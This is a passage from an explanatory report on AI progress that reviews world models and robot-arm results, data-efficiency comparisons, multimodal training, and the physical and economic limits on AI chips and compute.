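1. Software cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and hides some of them.
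2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers called embeddings.
3. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden blocks.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, uses the visible blocks to estimate the second encoder's embeddings for the hidden ones.
5. An algorithm adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

The encoder can leave unpredictable details, such as individual blades of grass, out of the embeddings. But it could also give every block the same embedding, which would make the predictor always right and the embeddings useless. To prevent this, the algorithm sets the second encoder's parameters to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's instead of adjusting them directly.

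After this training, the model could fill gaps in a video but couldn't predict the effect of a robot's movements. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video from a robot arm. This predictor takes the current embedding, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next embedding.

A person gives the model a photograph of the goal. The software tests 800 random movements in the predictor, keeps the ones that should bring the scene closest to the photograph, and samples new movements similar to them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the best movement and the process starts again.

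### Tests on robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
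| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to the same kind of arm. With Cosmos, the arm reached the right position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Choosing each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. This is good evidence that abstract prediction makes planning faster. The evidence that it also makes planning better is weaker, because Cosmos was so slow that it could test only a tenth as many movements as V-JEPA 2.

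Researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 with its tasks. For pick-and-place, they supplied two photographs of intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

Meta's RoboJEPA, from October 2026, receives its goal as a single photograph. Its largest version, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of trials at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at pick-and-place. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions, for reference. It scored 53% at pick-and-place but 5% at grasping and 0% at lifting, perhaps because its training data contained few examples of lifting. Neither system was close to reliable at moving a single object, and the scores can't be used to rank them because they received their goals in different forms.

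Design changes can still improve results substantially. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that represents a scene as separate objects instead of a grid of patches. It reports an overall success rate of 86.1% on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its success rate to 58.3%, so some of the earlier failures came from how the system made predictions rather than from a shortage of video.

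### Scaling laws for robots

RoboJEPA also provides a scaling law like those for language models. Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted the results of a robot's actions in unfamiliar scenes. They fitted this curve to the models with up to 2 billion parameters:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the prediction error, C is the training compute and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The other letters are fitted constants. The exponent changes as compute grows, unlike in an ordinary power law. The curve closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

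Models gained new abilities in a sensible order as training compute increased. In simulation, they could move the arm to a target after about 10^20 FLOP and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10^20. Moving around an obstacle took 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, and pushing an object towards a target took about 10^22. The largest training run used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

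Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with the present data and training method. For the real-robot test, the fitted constants put the largest run only 2% or 3% above the floor, E. This doesn't establish a lasting limit, because the fitted floor, like the one in the Chinchilla formula, depends partly on the curve and the training method. An ordinary power law, which extrapolated less accurately, gives a floor of 0.182 instead of 0.218. The floor also fell when the researchers trained models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

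One way round the shortage of robot data is to film people's hands. *EgoScale* (2026) describes pretraining on first-person video with hand tracking, which recovers some of the actions that ordinary video leaves out. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) summarises several such studies. EgoScale used more than 20,000 hours of video, and its error fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the data. HumanScale found that an hour of human video could be more useful for pretraining than an hour of robot data. Dyna-2 used a million hours of video and reported further gains, including on tasks with real robots.

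These results make a shortage of robot recordings look less serious than it did in 2024, but each further gain of the same size requires doubling the data. Going from 20,000 hours to a million takes between five and six doublings, and another five or six would require about 50 million hours. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that variety can help as well as volume. Hand tracking doesn't measure force, which matters for tasks such as tightening a screw.

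Dwarkesh points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks on their own. The comparison overstates the difference in learning speed, because the person has already spent years using their own hands. But it does show that many existing robots could do far more useful work with better control.

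### What video generators can do without special training

Video generators can also do tasks they weren't specifically trained for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced solved the task. They analysed 18,384 videos in all, judging 62 tasks by eye and measuring seven in detail.

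In one test, a red circle had to travel through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each 5 by 5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes, while Veo 2, which Google had announced about six months earlier, solved 14%. Veo 3 could also outline objects, complete symmetrical patterns and show which things would float. Specialised systems still did better on some of these tasks, such as finding edges in photographs, where the best of them scored 0.90 and Veo 3 scored 0.77.

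Scoring the best of ten attempts makes the model look more dependable than it is, since a user may not know which video is right. The wording of the instruction also changed the score on random symmetrical patterns by up to 64 percentage points. A language model rewrote each instruction before it was sent to Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read images, couldn't reliably solve the mazes or symmetry problems from the picture alone.

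The results are good evidence that predicting video teaches a network more than how things look. They don't show that the network can learn from little data, because Veo trained on a vast collection that may well include animations of people solving mazes. Veo's advantage over language models depended on the format. When Wiedemer and colleagues drew the mazes with text characters, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on the small mazes but did worse on the 9 by 9 ones.

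### An infant's view

Researchers can train a model on what a child sees by using video from head cameras. Aw and colleagues used 868 hours of such video, roughly three months of waking experience, from 34 children aged about five months to five years. In a stricter test, they used 132 hours from one child, or about 13 waking days.

Their model receives one video frame and 10% of the next, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly show how things have moved. The researchers can then extract other information from the model by making small changes to its input. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shift one patch of it and see which other parts of the predicted picture move too.

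The model judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy, ahead of GPT-4o and other large models from 2024. It came close to specialised systems at tracking motion and separating objects. When a hand pushed an object or removed its support, the model nearly always predicted the result better than a guess that nothing would change. When trained on internet video, V-JEPA 2 did about as well on these physical tests, but it did worse when Aw and colleagues trained it on the infants' recordings. The single-child model did almost as well as the one trained on all 34 children, even when it saw the recordings only once, roughly in order of the child's age.

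This is some of the best evidence that a system can learn basic physical understanding from a human amount of data. It complicates the case for JEPA, because the more data-efficient model predicted pixels. But much of that model's success came from the researchers' methods for extracting answers from it, and its performance dropped when they used a simpler one. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar methods into children, which could be compact enough to fit in the genome.

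The model did not learn names for things, and it was not tested on whether it understood that objects still exist when out of sight. Other researchers have trained models to connect words with objects using infants' recordings, but *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that questions remain about how robust and general that learning is. No model trained on a child's recordings has yet developed anything like a child's abilities.

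### How much practice driving takes

The gap in driving experience between a teenager and Waymo's driverless cars depends mostly on what counts as practice. A person needs 50 supervised hours by Florida's standard, or about 20 by Dwarkesh's estimate. Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million real miles, or billions including simulation.

| What the comparison counts | Person | Waymo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
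| 20 hours of lessons and real driving | 600 miles | 200 million miles | 330,000 |
| 50 hours of lessons and real driving | 1,500 miles | 200 million miles | 130,000 |
| All waking life to 16 and real driving | 82,000 hours | 6.7 million hours | 80 |
| All waking life to 16, and real and simulated driving | 82,000 hours | 73 million hours | 900 |

These estimates assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour, 14 waking hours a day and 2 billion simulated miles, the lowest figure that fits "billions". Dwarkesh puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times even after counting the teenager's earlier life. A gap that large is possible only if simulated miles are included. With real miles alone, the gap is about 80 times.

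Fifty hours understates the practice a good driver needs, because it produces only a beginner, and new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. Transformer's writer has driven for more than 14 years without an accident, but nearly all of that practice came after the driving test. The lifetime total is an overstatement because it includes many hours that are useless for driving, such as those spent drowsily looking at a ceiling.

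Waymo's real miles include trips with paying passengers, which its cars could make only once they already drove well. Many of those miles were probably uneventful, so the system learned little from them. It can learn more from a simulated mile because engineers can fill it with rare dangers, but it can also learn the wrong behavior if the simulation is inaccurate. The totals therefore don't show the minimum amount of driving data Waymo's system needed.

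Even the smallest ratio in the table is a large gap. The gap matters less for a fleet of cars, which share the training, than for a home robot, which has to learn where one family keeps its plates without thousands of hours of practice.

### Whether natural data improves reasoning

Researchers can test whether natural data helps with purely cognitive work by training similar models with and without it and comparing them on text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compares a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with others that also received 520 billion tokens of video, images or both. Adding plain video slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text and slightly worsened predictions of a less familiar collection of text. Adding captioned images did more harm, possibly because captions differ from normal writing.

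The benefits were mostly in the opposite direction. Adding text improved image generation, and general training on video helped a model predict what a robot would see as it moved around. Only about 1% of that model's data had to come from robot navigation. This supports broad pretraining for robots, but it is not evidence that training on robots' experience would make a model better at mathematics.

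In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of training text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests hardly changed. The one clear gain in text reasoning was on questions about mazes and maps described only in words, and it grew with model size, up to 3 billion active parameters. *More Than Seeing* (2026) also reports similar averages on 15 text tests with and without images, but some gains in coding and common sense.

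Hwang and colleagues trained an existing language model of 1.7 billion parameters on video without captions. After the same final training on images and questions, the model scored 5.1 points higher on image tests and 2.9 points higher on video tests than a version that had skipped the video. It averaged 48.9 on text tests, compared with 48.0 for the other version, but that difference is too small to mean much. The video-trained model was also 5.5 points ahead on one reasoning test, but repeating the final training from the same starting point could change that score by 11.7 points.

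The gains in that experiment levelled off after 30% of the video. The largest, 8.2 points, was in reading charts, which has little to do with how objects move. The model may therefore have become better at handling visual input in general without learning much about cause and effect. Hwang and colleagues suggest testing this by shuffling the frames, since a model that learns from events should do worse when the events appear in the wrong order.

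So far, natural data has mainly added visual and physical skills, and the best evidence of a wider benefit is limited to spatial reasoning. If AGI means only cognitive work, it is therefore hard to argue that it needs a breakthrough in this area. The argument is much stronger if AGI must also do jobs like plumbing and nursing, because even the best robot results covered here involve simple movements of one or two objects.

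Larger models could still benefit more broadly. The language models in these experiments were small, and *Beyond Language Modeling* estimates that the best ratio of visual data to text rises 51-fold as a model grows from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. None of the experiments tested the strongest claim for world models, that learning physical cause and effect improves planning in fields such as business. RoboJEPA was trained to predict at most ten short steps ahead, while a plan to enter a new market can take years to succeed or fail.

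## Processors: how far current chips can go, and what might replace them

Learning from video takes a lot of computation, and so do the repeated passes and ensembles that get more out of scarce text. Developers do most of this work on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications at once, or on similar chips such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

Compute could stop growing for three reasons. Factories and power companies may not supply enough chips and electricity, though money and construction can relieve that shortage. A single training run may be unable to use all the chips a company owns, because the chips have to exchange data, and money and construction can't make the signals between them travel faster. Chips may also stop getting more efficient.

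### The supply of chips and power

In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP to be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI's power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected better chips to cut the power needed fourfold, 8-bit arithmetic to halve it and longer runs to cut it threefold. Power demand would then rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts (GW). That is about 0.5% of US generating capacity, but several times what a large aluminium smelter uses.

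Training compute has so far grown fast enough to reach that target. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the start of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year since 2020.

The supply of chips also looks sufficient. Epoch AI measures it in H100 equivalents, each of which can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The 2024 estimate implies that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 22 million of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.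 If the worldwide total grows 2.5-fold a year and one run can use a tenth of it, there will be enough chips by late 2028. If growth slows to 1.7-fold a year, there will be enough around the end of 2030.

Individual sites have grown even faster. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle later reached the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, with 1.1 GW of power, before newer sites overtook it. The record for power at one site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, going from 1.1 GW to 6 GW would take about two years.

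The main doubts are about the end of the decade. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote in November 2026 that data centres planned for 2027 were largely secure but those planned for 2028 were less so, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. Money is also getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

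Training runs also can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. A share of 2% today would reach 100% in less than six years. Developers can delay this a little with longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic, but they also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 analysis that found demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

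Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model can generate text.

### Why more chips cannot always shorten a run

Training updates the model's parameters in many steps, each based on a batch of tokens. A step needs the updated parameters from the previous one, so two steps can't run at once. Within a step, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order and then in reverse.

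Engineers can divide the rest of the work among chips in four ways:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups have to combine their results before every update.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the tables of parameters within a layer. The chips have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications.
- **Pipeline parallelism** assigns successive layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line.
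- **Expert parallelism** works only for models in which each token passes through a few specialised parts of a layer, called experts. Different chips hold different experts.

Developers combine these methods. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, was trained with 64-way data parallelism, 8-way tensor parallelism and 8-way pipeline parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

Adding more chips gives each one a smaller piece of the work, and when the pieces are too small, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Multiplying two square tables with d rows takes d³ multiplications and moves about 3d² numbers in and out of memory, so halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data movement only fourfold. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte, so with 8-bit numbers the tables need about 900 rows to keep it busy. The links between chips cause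 a similar problem, and they are slower than a chip's own memory.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modeled how data movement slows training runs lasting three months. In their model, each H100 GPU in a cluster falls below 80% of the useful speed it can reach alone when the run reaches about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The older A100 reaches this point later, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia sped up the H100's arithmetic more than its memory and links.

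Beyond that point, extra chips still help, but less. When bandwidth (the rate at which data can move) is the bottleneck, doubling the number of chips makes the cluster about 60% to 70% faster. A developer with enough money can keep adding chips, so the limit is cost.

### The latency wall

A harder limit comes from latency, the short delay before a chip can finish even a tiny multiplication and share the result. It sets a minimum time for each step, however many chips the developer buys. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures give the limit as follows:

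1. A model with 100 blocks of layers does two multiplications per block on the way forward and two on the way back. That is 400 multiplications, one after another.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months contain about 7.8 million seconds, enough for about 2.2 billion steps.
4. At 4 million tokens per step, the run can process about 8.6 quadrillion tokens.
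5. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount of text for a model with about 430 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

In general, the largest possible run is:

C = 0.3 × (b × t / (4 × n × τ))²

Here b is the number of tokens per batch, t is the length of the run, n is the number of blocks and τ is the delay for each multiplication. Because of the square, halving the delay allows a run four times as large. Errors in the inputs also have a squared effect, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that the result could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gets the same 2 × 10^31 for a model with 120 blocks.

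The formula suggests an easy way out, which is to use bigger batches and take fewer steps. But a batch is a sample, which the algorithm uses to estimate the best direction for each update. Once the estimate is good, more tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation in which a batch of size b achieves this fraction of the most progress a single step can make:

1 / (1 + b₀/b)

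A training step at the critical batch size, b₀, makes half the maximum progress a step can make. A step with a batch ten times larger makes 91% of the maximum, so it uses ten times as many tokens for only 1.8 times as much progress.

Larger models can use larger batches, but nobody has established how much larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run 1,000 times larger could use batches about three times as big. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a rule closer to the cube root, which would allow batches ten times as big. Under DeepSeek's rule, efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Under another rule that Epoch AI tried, it starts to fall at 3 × 10^30. Better hardware is unlikely to raise the limit by as much as these rules do, so the limit depends less on the chips than on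 how batch size grows with compute, which is an open question about algorithms.

Better hardware would still help, especially if latency and bandwidth improved together. The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates of how large a training run could be before efficiency falls. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, joined only eight GPUs in the systems they studied.

| Hardware | Ordinary models | Models with experts |
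|---|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both changes | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

Manufacturers have already moved in this direction. Google's newer systems link between 256 and 9,216 chips, according to the forum post *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. The figure of 2 × 10^28 is therefore out of date for the newest hardware, though since 2017 latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of GPU performance.

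If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's size, they will pass 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027 and reach the latency wall in early 2032. They would probably become too expensive before then. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, and reaching the wall would take 20 times as much compute.

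These estimates cover pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. If each attempt takes an hour and starts only after the previous update, developers can make only 2,160 updates in three months. They can run many attempts at once and begin new ones before the last update is ready, but for an agent that practises week-long tasks, time could limit training long before the supply of chips does.

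### How efficient a chip can become

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 at full speed uses about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules per 8-bit operation, or about 120 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

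Chips can't get anywhere near closing that gap. A single 8-bit multiplication involves hundreds of smaller operations on bits, and every signal has to be much stronger than the random motion of electrons to avoid errors. Chips also spend energy charging the wires that carry the signals. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) accounts for these energy uses and gives a central estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. According to Epoch AI, the efficiency of the GPUs used for AI improved 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, chips would reach the estimated limit in about 21 years.

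### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the useful gains will end much sooner. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) starts from the problem of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data stored far from the processor still has to travel to it. This is why a chip's larger memory caches are slower than its small ones, and why most of the chip's area now goes to memory. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic units, but it couldn't supply data fast enough to use them fully.

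Dettmers argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, Nvidia and its rivals have relied on one-time improvements, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and a move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so there is little room to reduce precision further. He expects that improvements in connecting chips within racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.

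He connects this to the diminishing returns in scaling laws. For years, GPUs improved fast enough to offset them and keep costs manageable. Without those improvements, costs grow exponentially. He therefore expected scaling to continue for one or two more years.

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied within days. In Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he points out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. He also notes that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their abilities didn't yet reflect the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

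The 20% matches Meta's own figures for pretraining Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs. In a passage that Nesov quotes, Meta reports 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, which is 20% of an H100's 8-bit maximum. Fu also expected gains from 4-bit training, and NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that it is 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training for a 405-billion-parameter model. But the choice of format matters, because a competing 4-bit format needed 36% more training tokens to reach the same loss.

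The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest, because Dettmers writes mainly about how fast a chip can go and Fu about how much of that speed developers use. The unused speed Fu describes is also limited. Raising use from 20% of a chip's peak speed to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, which is only one year's growth at the recent rate, and no large run gets close to 100%. A more realistic doubling would equal about five months of growth.

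Dettmers's claim that value for money stopped improving in 2018 looks wrong. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while Epoch AI reports that their cost doubled every 13 months. Each dollar therefore bought about a third more computing power every year. Dettmers could reply that much of this gain came from the one-time improvements on his list, but the list kept growing for years after 2018, and it is hard to predict which improvement will be the last.

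His deadline for scaling is the end of 2027. One year in, chip supply was still growing 2.5-fold a year. The faster growth in capacity for agents also suggests that better memory and links were still helping in 2026, as he had expected they would for a while. If he is right about what comes next, developers will have to buy more chips instead of better ones, and costs will rise faster. That would make AGI more expensive but would not rule it out. The claim in his title also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work.

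By January 2026, when the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed on many points. Both recommended using AI agents, and Fu said agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a GPU works. If so, AI could help developers use the idle 80%.

### Other ways to do the same arithmetic

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows much more efficient machines than GPUs. Engineers are developing wafer-scale, analog and photonic processors, which still mostly multiply tables of numbers, as GPUs do, but are designed to move less data or use less energy.

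Chipmakers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of separate chips. The American company Cerebras keeps most of the wafer as a single processor. Its 2024 model has 900,000 cores with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them, and the cores can read that memory at 21 petabytes a second. That is about 330 times the 64 terabytes a second that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives for a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

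Reading speed matters because a language model writes one token at a time and has to read all the parameters it uses for each token. If it uses 40 billion one-byte parameters, the GPU server can't write more than 1,600 tokens a second for one user. A wafer can go much faster, which is useful for live conversation. But a GPU server can read the parameters once and use them for many users at the same time, which makes each token cheaper. SemiAnalysis therefore considers GPUs better for serving many people and purpose-built systems better for very quick replies.

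Wafer-scale chips have handled much larger models than the other alternatives. Cerebras trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters in 2023, and in 2024 it ran Meta's 405-billion-parameter model at almost 1,000 tokens a second. The main weakness of wafer-scale chips is limited memory. A model with 5 trillion one-byte parameters would fill about 114 wafers, and the links between wafers would bring back some of the delays that a single wafer avoids.

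Analog in-memory chips avoid moving the parameters. Each parameter is stored as the conductance of a tiny device, which is how easily current flows through it, and the inputs are applied as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance multiplied by the voltage, and the currents add up where the wires join. With conductances of 2 and 3 and voltages of 1 and 4, the total current is 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14. The chip computes this in one operation, without reading the 2 or the 3 from memory.

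In 2023, IBM researchers used five such chips to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million parameters. At best, a chip did about 12 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 3 trillion for an H100 at 8 bits. This lead is modest, given that the network was less than a thousandth the size of a large language model and that GPUs also gain from 4-bit arithmetic. The currents are also slightly inaccurate, the stored values drift, and converting between currents and digital numbers uses energy. Training is harder than inference because it has to repeatedly change every parameter by tiny, precise amounts.

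Photonic processors calculate with light. They split a beam, adjust the parts and recombine them so that the brightness of the recombined light gives the result of a multiplication. Light passes through the circuit almost instantly and loses little energy as heat. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter described a processor that ran ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, a 2018 language model, nearly as accurately as an electronic chip. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, which is less than 1 trillion operations per joule and fewer than an H100 does.

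Light is also hard to store, and one beam doesn't easily control another. Photonic processors therefore need electronics for memory and some calculations, and converting signals between light and electricity uses up much of the saving. Light is more promising for carrying data between chips, where it can supply the bandwidth that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found so valuable. It can't remove latency, because a signal takes about half a microsecond to cross 100 metres of optical fibre.

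Replacing GPUs with any of these three would only make the same kinds of models cheaper to train and run, although wafer-scale chips might also push the latency wall back somewhat.

### Chips that might suit different algorithms

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends a brief pulse, called a spike, only when the total passes a threshold. Neurons that receive no signals use very little power, and each one has its memory close by. A GPU processing a video of an empty room repeats nearly all of its calculations for every frame, while a neuromorphic chip with a suitable camera would do almost nothing until something moved.

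Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, introduced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. In 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They estimated that it could generate text up to three times as fast as a similar transformer on a small GPU, with half the energy, which would be useful in a phone or a robot. But language models keep most of their units active most of the time, so they gain little from a chip that saves energy when neurons are inactive. Spiking neurons are also difficult to train, because backpropagation works by measuring the effects of very small changes, and a spiking neuron either fires or doesn't.

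These chips are interesting for AGI because each connection can change according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. A system with such local rules could keep learning while in use, without sending every experience back to a data centre. It would still need an effective learning rule that doesn't overwrite old skills, which a chip can't supply.

Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that other chips have to suppress. Their circuits fluctuate between possible states and spend the most time in the most likely ones. Reading a circuit's state gives a random sample, like rolling a loaded die. GPUs need many steps of arithmetic to produce such samples. Diffusion models depend on this kind of sampling, as do methods that compare many possible explanations.

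The evidence so far comes from very small problems. Researchers at Normal Computing, an American start-up, built a prototype with eight connected circuits and used it to draw samples and invert small matrices. In 2025, another start-up, Extropic, estimated that its design could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test with about 10,000 times less energy. That figure comes from calculations and simulations of a future chip, and the test used tiny greyscale pictures. It is unclear whether the saving would hold for a model that writes software, because transformers do relatively little sampling for each token and a great deal of ordinary multiplication.

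A GPU can simulate both kinds of chip, but more slowly. Researchers can test whether spiking or sampling methods learn from less data before anyone builds the hardware, at least on small problems. This is a good reason to think new processors are more likely to be helpful for AGI than necessary. It isn't conclusive, because a method can need a large scale to show its advantages, and people tend to abandon ideas that run badly on the machines they have. Sara Hooker's 2020 paper "The Hardware Lottery" argues that unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades, until GPUs happened to suit them.

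Even a clearly successful new kind of processor would take time to spread. Epoch AI found that new number formats have taken three to four years to become widespread, even though they run on GPUs and leave most of the software unchanged. A processor that needs its own algorithms, programming tools and factories would probably take longer.

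## What the record of recent models shows

Predictions that AI would stall have been public long enough to compare with the models that followed. This comparison can't separate the effects of model size, training data, RL and tools the way an experiment could, because developers changed them all at once. But it covers the largest systems, which few outside researchers can afford to train.

### The slowdown reported in late 2024

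In November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similarly disappointing progress at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. One suggested cause was a shortage of good training text.

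OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's, whereas each earlier model in the series had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Under a scaling law, improvement depends on the multiple by which compute grows, and a tenfold increase is half the usual hundredfold step. A smaller improvement than usual was therefore likely even if pretraining was working as well as ever.

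AI as a whole kept improving. OpenAI had released o1 two months before the reports appeared, and over the next year reasoning models made large gains in mathematics and programming through RL and longer inference. Developers also went back to larger pretraining runs. Rodriguez mentions in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from early 2026, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors.

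### How much pretraining contributed in 2026

The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.2. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. The measure tracks pretraining alone, before RL.

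OpenAI's researchers also credited new pretraining ideas for recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes interviews in which the pretraining team named central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. All the ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra came from people. The team developed some of those for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

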